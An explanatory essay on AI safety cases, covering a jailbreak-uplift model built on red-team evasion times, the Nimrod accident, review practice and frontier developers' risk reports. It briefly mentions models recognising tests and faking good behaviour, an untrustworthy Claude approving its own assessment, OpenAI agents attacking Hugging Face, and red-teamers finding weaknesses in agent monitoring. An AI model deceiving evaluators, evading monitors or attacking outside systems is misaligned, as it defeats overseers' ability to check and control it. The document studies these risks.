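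Most inputs are expert guesses. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the time budgets and the chances of success without the assistant. They also estimate the chances of success with the unprotected assistant and the number of useful requests per day, though they can base these on capability tests. Only the time needed to evade the safeguards comes mainly from the red team, and it includes an expert adjustment for illegal methods.

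Small changes to these guesses can decide the result. The uplift doubles from 5 to 10 if attackers with 12 months and the protected assistant succeed 2% of the time instead of 1.5%, or if there are 20 attempts a year instead of 10. No red-team exercise could show which number of attempts is right. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right as long as the developer publishes the inputs, because others can then dispute a particular number.

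### Three policies and a month to respond

An estimate made before release becomes outdated once many more people start looking for jailbreaks. The imaginary developer therefore follows three standing policies:

1. It tests the assistant and its safeguards before release, and releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
2. It keeps testing after release. The red team may spend months on an attack, and it searches social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as real attackers would.
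3. If a test predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer fixes the problem within one month. It improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

The paper describes the one-month limit as arbitrary, but checks it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak appears at some point after release and makes all the safeguards useless. The risk then rises gradually because attackers still need time to carry out their plans. With the paper's example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough.

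The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. A widely shared jailbreak could well attract people who would not otherwise have tried, which would make the risk rise faster.

With the invented numbers, if the safeguards fail completely and are never fixed, the annual uplift eventually rises from 5 to 73, more than seven times the threshold. Attackers with a one-month budget make six attempts a year. Those who start when the safeguards fail finish a month later with a 0.1% chance of success instead of zero, which adds harm at a rate of 6 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 6 units a year. This raises the uplift from 5 to 11, which is above the threshold even without counting the help that more patient attackers have received. A one-month response is therefore too slow, and the developer needs to respond faster or start with stronger safeguards.

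If the threshold applies to the total for a year, and we treat the uplift as 73 during the failure and 5 otherwise, the safeguards can be down for 5/68 of the year, or about 27 days. This figure is rough. The harm wouldn't begin at once, but after the developer fixed the safeguards, attackers would still have the answers they had collected.

### The claim tree

Clymer and colleagues combine the tests, the model and the policies in one argument. In slightly condensed form, it reads:

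- C0: The assistant does not raise the risk of this class of harm above the threshold.
  - C1: It could do so only by helping novices along the one route. Evidence: expert assessment of capability tests.
  - C2: While the safeguards and policies remain in place, the risk along that route stays below the threshold.
    - C2.1: The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month. Evidence: its policies.
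    - C2.2: The evaluations do not underestimate the risk one month ahead.
      - The test requests are representative. Evidence: expert assessment.
      - The tested safeguards are a fair stand-in for those in use. Evidence: a comparison of the two, and expert assessment.
      - Red-team members are more skilled than novices on average, and have enough resources and motivation. Evidence: their qualifications, access and pay.
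      - The model behaves under test as it does in use. Evidence: reasons why the likely exceptions do not apply.
      - The time lost to bans is not overstated. Evidence: the separate test of bans, and expert assessment.
      - The uplift model does not underestimate the risk, even if the safeguards suddenly fail. Evidence: expert assessment.
    - C2.3: The estimated risk one month ahead is below the threshold.
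  - C3: The safeguards will stay in place or improve. Evidence: the developer's policies, and the lack of outsiders who seem willing and able to remove them.

Writing the argument out like this makes it easier to attack. The evidence for C2.1 is the developer's own policy, which shows what the developer intends to do but not whether it can. A record of practice drills, which Clymer and colleagues recommend, would be better evidence.

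In the paper's summary, the month in C2.1 begins when the developer sees the risk rising *towards* the threshold, but in the full version it begins when the developer identifies risk *above* the threshold. Only the summary's wording supports the top claim, because the full version would let the risk stay above the threshold for a month without the developer breaking its policy.

Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models didn't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Models have since become much better at recognising tests, so a developer writing this case today would need new evidence that the model behaves the same in tests as in deployment. They also argued that even a model with goals of its own would be unlikely to want to help novices cause this harm, and this argument is less likely to become outdated.

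The method works best when the attacker needs many answers over several weeks, because the safeguards then slow the attacker down a lot and the developer has time to react. If a few answers are enough, or the harm can follow within days, a month is far too long a response time. A threat with many possible routes, such as malicious software, is also difficult because no set of test requests can cover every route. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that are especially easy or close to legitimate work, because attackers who can't get those answered probably can't get the others answered either.

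When experts are unsure, they can choose cautious numbers, but the caution compounds because the estimates are multiplied together. If they double the number of attempts, the damage and all the chances of success, the protected assistant's uplift rises from 5 to 40. The developer would then have to withhold the assistant even though the best estimate of its uplift is half the threshold. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this cautious risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

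## Reviewing the safety case and keeping it up to date

The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod surveillance aircraft was finished in 2005. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod took on fuel from a tanker on its way to a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later, the crew got a fire warning. The aircraft exploded before it could land, killing all 14 people on board.

### What the Nimrod case missed

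RAF Nimrod XV230 was lost after fuel escaped and caught fire on an exposed part of a hot pipe. The government's review of the accident, led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave and quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified this fire risk and prevented the loss. The actual safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

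By the rule of three, 30 years of flying without a catastrophic fire shows with 95% confidence only that the fleet averages fewer than one such fire every ten years, and only if the aircraft and their use stay the same, which they did not. Haddon-Cave's speech *“PIPER 25” OIL & GAS UK CONFERENCE*, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, lists old fuel leaks that had alarmed nobody, much heavier use from the late 1990s, and ageing aircraft whose retirement was repeatedly delayed. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod, and nobody drew the right conclusion from that either.

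Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* quotes the Haddon-Cave review's verdict that the Nimrod safety case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Many other military safety cases were long, obscure and written by consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Auditors tended to check the process used to produce a case rather than whether it was right. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but recommended that they be short, written in-house with the staff who operate the aircraft, and revised as experience accumulates.

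### How a reviewer attacks a case

A reviewer who wants to avoid another Nimrod has to try to break the argument. For the retailer's refund agent, the reviewer starts by listing defeaters. Some would make a claim false, such as a disclosure that a customer reported and the grader missed. Others leave the evidence intact but undermine its support for the claim. For example, if the retailer drew all its test conversations from daytime chats, the clean result is genuine but may not hold at night, when customers are tired and share devices. Writing down the whole list before checking any of it helps, because reviewers may be tempted to stop looking after a few doubts have proved harmless.

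Next, the reviewer opens the evidence file for each claim. In the retailer's diagram, the evidence for the clean test is labelled "Test report". That report might describe version 13 of the agent when the claim is about version 14, or show that the team extended the test after an early disclosure.

Shared assumptions are harder to spot because every branch of the argument looks sound by itself. The retailer's grader found no disclosures in the tests, caught most of the planted ones, and now finds few in live use. All three results depend on the same AI model, which did all the grading, and one team wrote all the planted disclosures, in English. If the model overlooks addresses in Polish messages, all three results will be falsely reassuring. Three checks that each miss 15% of disclosures would together miss only 0.3% if their errors were unrelated, but they can miss the full 15% if they all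 miss the same ones.

Finally, the reviewer sets aside the retailer's argument and argues for the opposite conclusion, that the agent discloses data in more than 1 in 100,000 conversations. This changes what the reviewer looks for. A reviewer who had done this in February would have listed the ways another customer's details could reach the agent, including through clerks' notes.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed making this a formal step, in which reviewers weigh a "risk case" against the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history is a reason for caution, but risk cases may still be useful as a supplement even though they failed as a replacement.

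Some doubts will remain after the writer has answered the rest, and a named person then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. If a review leaves no doubts, the reviewer probably didn't look hard enough.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, argued in 2011 that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will notice evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made a related criticism, which Feakins and colleagues discuss. He argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

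One reply from defenders of safety cases is that a good case already contains the hazard analysis Leveson asks for, so she is describing a badly made one. Feakins and colleagues answer Greenblatt in the same way, arguing that for safety engineers the point of a case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development. This is true of the textbook method, but the team that wrote the Nimrod safety case had the same textbooks and still produced a flawed case.

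A better reply is that an explicit argument gives critics specific claims to challenge. A developer who believes a model is safe will be biased with or without a safety case, and that bias is harder to spot in a pile of test results than in a written chain of claims. Writing out the argument can also teach the developer something. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Joshua Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking among researchers. His example is a fault too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to appear in use, a problem he says people run into when they think about safety cases.

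None of these replies would reassure anyone if the person who writes the safety case also decides whether it is convincing. The bias matters much less when someone else reviews the case and has the time and authority to reject it.

There is very little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson complained that most of the literature explained how to write a safety case without examining whether writing one worked. The British regulator's 1995 evaluation of offshore safety cases relied on risk figures from the operators' own cases. Better evidence is hard to get because major accidents are rare and other things usually change at the same time as the rules. An industry that averages one disaster every 20 years has a 37% chance of getting through the next 20 years without one even if nothing improves. It would need 60 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that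 the rate had fallen at all. The Nimrod's safety case was bad, but a single case is weak evidence about the average one.

### Putting numbers on confidence

Reviewers disagree about whether they should express their remaining doubts as numbers. For example, a reviewer might be 95% confident in each of the four subclaims that a top claim depends on. If the four doubts are unrelated, confidence in all four together is 81%. If a single hidden flaw is behind all of them, it is 95%, because the subclaims are either all true or all false. With 20 subclaims, the same two assumptions give 36% and 95%. The combined confidence therefore depends mainly on how the doubts are related, which nobody can measure.

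Researchers have proposed many methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed them in 2017 and showed that they can produce implausible results. Most of the methods' inventors had supported them with an example where the answer looked reasonable, not with an experiment. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a frontier model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. They found the numbers hard to estimate, but the attempt improved the case.

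For now, confidence figures seem most useful for finding disagreements and deciding what to test next. If two reviewers give the retailer's grader 95% and 60%, the difference is worth discussing, and the claim with the lowest figure is a good candidate for the next round of testing. A rule such as "release if confidence exceeds 90%" would mostly reward reviewers for being optimistic.

### The York critique

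Feakins and colleagues at the University of York, where much of safety case practice originated, think that frontier AI developers use the term "safety case" without adopting most of the method. Developers justify using safety cases by pointing to their success in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record is no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI unless developers also adopt the techniques those industries use.

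The main technique Feakins and colleagues find missing is considering the system's whole life. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues frame their safety case around a "deployment window" and the decision to release. UK AISI researchers mention earlier stages but propose a separate "pretraining safety case". Feakins and colleagues object that decisions in development affect each other, so an argument about one stage can miss a danger that arises from several together. The UK researchers also imply that arguments about organisational culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest the opposite, because the more dangerous and opaque a system is, the more its safety depends on the people around it.

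Feakins and colleagues also think that developers define hazards too narrowly. An AI system may learn a goal its developers didn't intend, but some definitions in the field don't count this as a hazard if it harms some users without causing billions of dollars in damage. They want developers, regulators and users to agree on what counts as a hazard before anyone writes the argument.

In one approach, a developer first tries to eliminate each hazard, then reduces what it can't eliminate, and finally documents what remains for a "risk owner" to accept. For example, the developer can't remove all knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse requests for it. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also has the model reason about safety rules before it answers. Training on human feedback can make a model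 more sycophantic, so the risk owner has to decide whether to accept that side effect.

The sketch is useful because it shows where someone had to make a decision, but it is less convincing as a method for catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative techniques will struggle with frontier AI. They note that even a negligible chance of human extinction would seem to have infinite severity, and suggest that the British "reasonably practicable" rule eases the problem. It is hard to see how, since no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm. The top goal in their worked example, that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", is also an absolute claim, which is hard to reconcile with their insistence that some risk always remains.

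Long (2026) raises a harder objection in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, drawing on his experience as a PhD student among York's safety researchers. He argues that people who apply the researchers' methods to a highly capable AI system immediately run into unsolved scientific problems. The methods also usually cover harm from intended use, not from adversaries. If Long is right, the York remedy is sound, but nobody yet knows how to follow it in full.

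### Starting with imperfect cases

Developers are releasing models before the science is ready. Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases help developers carry out the plans in their safety frameworks, and several research groups have published sketches of safety cases on this basis. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* describes its own contribution as a small step that lacks crucial details, but developers can still use such a sketch to identify evidence they would need and don't have.

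The danger is that companies will use a sketch of a safety case to justify releasing a model, even though the sketch is too rough to show when a release should be stopped. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers proposals under which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so reviewers would fall back on judgement calls under strong commercial pressure, and companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

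Westover also thinks a check before release comes too late, because thieves could steal a dangerous model even if its developer never releases it. He would rather limit AI research directly, for example by barring companies from doing that research with models less than six months old. He still supports risk assessment and wants a mature science of it.

Supporters and critics of imperfect safety cases can both be right about different uses. An imperfect case is valuable when its gaps lead to more tests or stricter limits, but harmful when people treat it as permission. Reviewers can often tell which is happening by checking whether the case has ever led anyone to delay or change anything.

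### Keeping the case current

Even a good safety case describes the system only as it was when the case was finished. Haddon-Cave's list of faults included cases that nobody touched after approval, which engineers call shelf-ware. The retailer can prevent this by giving every important claim an owner, an indicator measured in live use, an expiry date for its evidence and a list of changes that require the claim to be reviewed.

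| Claim | Owner | Indicator | Evidence expires after | Changes that reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100,000 conversations contains a disclosure | Data protection lead | Confirmed disclosures | 6 months | New model, tool or customer group |
| The order tool opens only the logged-in account | Head of order systems | Blocked lookups | 3 months | Any edit to the tool or the login |
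| The grader catches at least 85% of disclosures | Test lead | Planted disclosures caught | 1 month | New model behind the grader, new language or message format |
| Clerks can take over difficult conversations | Customer service lead | Long waits at handover | 3 months | New shifts, offices or targets |

Expiry dates are needed because the list of changes will be incomplete, as the mixed-up notes in March showed. They also limit the damage from small edits that seemed harmless. If the retailer edits the prompt every week and each edit has a 2% chance of breaking something that the smaller tests miss, there is a 41% chance of at least one such break within six months. The chance within three months is 23%, so the retailer might decide to run the full test that often.

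An expiry date on evidence is useful only if something happens when the evidence expires. The simplest rule is to suspend the permission that depends on it. The agent can then still answer general questions, but it can't look up orders until the owner has renewed the evidence.

The retailer should also decide in advance who may release, restrict or withdraw the agent. Releasing it should require more agreement than restricting or withdrawing it. Any engineer on duty can switch off order lookups without asking, and the data protection lead can withdraw the whole agent. Releasing a new version or bringing back a withdrawn one requires signatures from both the data protection lead and the head of customer service. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch shouldn't be able to appoint the reviewer.

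Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the risk reports for its most capable models. The company must also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do, or if a new integration raises the risk.

### One update, from proposal to rollback

In September the retailer wants version 15 of the agent to book couriers for returned goods. The safety case shows that this is a bigger change than the engineers say. They describe it as a small addition because the agent already knows the customer's address.

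The claim about the order tool is still true, because nobody has changed that tool. But it is no longer enough to show that the agent can't reach a stranger's address, because version 15 can also use the courier firm's system. The reviewer tries that system and finds that it accepts any order number and replies with the collection address. The engineers add the order tool's account check to the courier tool and strip the address from its replies, so that the agent sees only a booking reference.

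Other claims need work too. The 353,000 clean test conversations were with version 14, so that evidence no longer applies. Repeating the main test costs about £35,000, at 10p a conversation. Customers' old chats contain few courier bookings by an agent, so the test lead adds conversations that use the new tool. The grader has never assessed a courier confirmation, so the team plants disclosures in some and measures the grader's detection rate again. The claim about clerks stays as it was, and its owner records why. Version 15 passes, both managers sign, and 1% of conversations go to the new version.

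Version 14 normally has about one blocked lookup in 1,000 conversations, or 50 a day. On its first day, version 15 has four in 500 conversations, compared with the normal 0.5. The day's total is about 54, far below the alarm limit of 75. Anyone who looks at each version separately will notice the increase, since four or more would occur by chance only about once in 600 days. If nobody does, version 15 will have 40 blocked lookups a day at the 10% stage, bringing the total to 85 and triggering the preset response. The retailer then returns everyone to version 14, which it may do only because it also kept that version's evidence up to date.

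No customer's data has leaked. People were trying to return presents using the buyers' order numbers, and the new check stopped every attempt. The product team proposes raising the limit to 150. The data protection lead refuses because the limit would then miss a real fault in the order tool. Instead, the lead has the software count blocked courier bookings separately. The agent also gets a clear message for people returning presents. Version 15 goes out again two weeks later, and the safety case records the alarm, the explanation and the new indicator.

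### Software that maintains the case

Tracing every update by hand takes time, so researchers have tried to automate part of it. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", which engineers would revise throughout a system's life using data from its operation. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Their software would link a safety case's claims to test results and safety indicators and flag the claims that a change calls into question, but people would still revise the argument. The researchers demonstrated the approach on a safety case template for cyberattack risks and stressed that it can't compensate for a bad initial argument.

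*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao), presented at AAAI 2026, a large AI conference, describes a prototype that goes further and blocks the release itself. Each piece of evidence becomes a machine-readable record with the property, the measure, the result, the test conditions, a description for people, a link to the test log, and a digital fingerprint of the exact model or dataset. If someone swaps the model, the fingerprint no longer matches, which would have exposed the retailer's report about version 13.

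Rules then determine what happens to these records as developers combine components. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, a cautious rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. Some true-or-false claims must become scores. For example, "This dataset contains no personal data" is true or false, but after training, the corresponding claim about the model is a score for how well it resists attempts to find out what it has memorised. Finally, a program compares the records with a preset policy and allows or blocks the release.

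This would catch the most common failure, a busy team releasing a version without the required test. But the program can only check what the policy mentions. In one of Zhao's examples, a system that answers questions from stored documents counts as "truthful" if its data are certified and it retrieves the right documents more than 90% of the time. The definition doesn't cover whether the model reports those documents correctly. A refund agent could find the current refund policy every time, misstate it to customers and still pass. Taking the lowest of the parts' scores has a similar weakness, because it can miss a fault in how sound parts work together, like the one that mixed up the retailer's notes. An automatic gate is therefore best for enforcing decisions that people have already thought through, and someone has to keep testing the policy for gaps.

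### What frontier developers do

In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for training its most advanced models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new properties emerge at each level of capability. Applying safety cases to training answers part of the York critique and part of Westover's, because training comes before release.

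*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI guidelines that include several of the mechanisms above. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case must look for flaws in it, estimate the risk independently and write a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause all affected runs when a discovery, such as a new security hole, may invalidate the case. The company was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

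OpenAI had already made one such decision. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused some frontier training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that it held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. This resembles the retailer's choice between restricting and withdrawing, except that OpenAI worked out its conditions for restarting only after the incident had happened.

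The safety case for a training run relies heavily on monitoring, which outsiders soon found reasons to doubt. METR's *Updates* records that in October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents during three weeks of attacks on it. In a safety case, each weakness is a defeater that needs an answer.

Allowing dissenting reports also achieves little if people are afraid to write them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the company's norms and warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but a company that relies on internal dissent has to convince its staff that dissent is safe,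 whatever the reasons for a particular dismissal.

Anthropic publishes the most detailed arguments. The misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight numbered claims, with subclaims and a list of limitations. It is a safety case in most respects, and reviewers can treat it as one. Claim 3, for example, is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". It has four supporting claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training process itself and tests of the model. All four are weaker than Claim 3, as two are that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely".

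Four modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, so a reviewer would ask what they have in common. One limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken the evidence from tests of the current model and probably from experience with earlier models too. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch mistakes but is almost no evidence that Claude is trustworthy, because an untrustworthy Claude would have reason to approve the assessment.

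Anthropic has had METR review its risk reports since October 2025. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October 2026 review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not independently check its evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. The reviewers changed some wording after Anthropic commented, but did not change any of their conclusions.

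METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research beyond human control. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters more than the agreement, because a threshold is meant to mark when a company should change its behaviour, and two well-informed readers can't agree whether this one has been reached. Anthropic had also revised its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons since its previous risk report, and it listed both changes openly.

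METR published that review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. By then METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Outside reviews at this pace come too late to inform the decision to use the current model, though they can improve the next safety case.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use. The company reviews these cases itself. OpenAI has since proposed rules that would bind several developers at once. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds, starting with how well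 people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't yet define the first threshold or the criteria for passing.

### Driverless cars

Makers of driverless cars are closer to having a legal duty. In January 2026 a United Nations working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving systems and sent it for a final vote in June. It would require a manufacturer to run an audited safety management system, submit a safety case, pass track and road tests, and report on how its cars perform in use. UN vehicle regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so this one is unlikely to bind anyone before 2027, and then only in countries that apply it.

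The carmaker's argument is easier to write than the frontier developer's. The carmaker can list the roads, speeds and weather in which the car may drive itself, compare the car's crashes with those of human drivers, and restrict the car to fewer roads when the evidence is weak. Under the draft regulation, the carmaker has to convince an authority that can refuse approval, whereas OpenAI's guidelines give the veto to its own executives.
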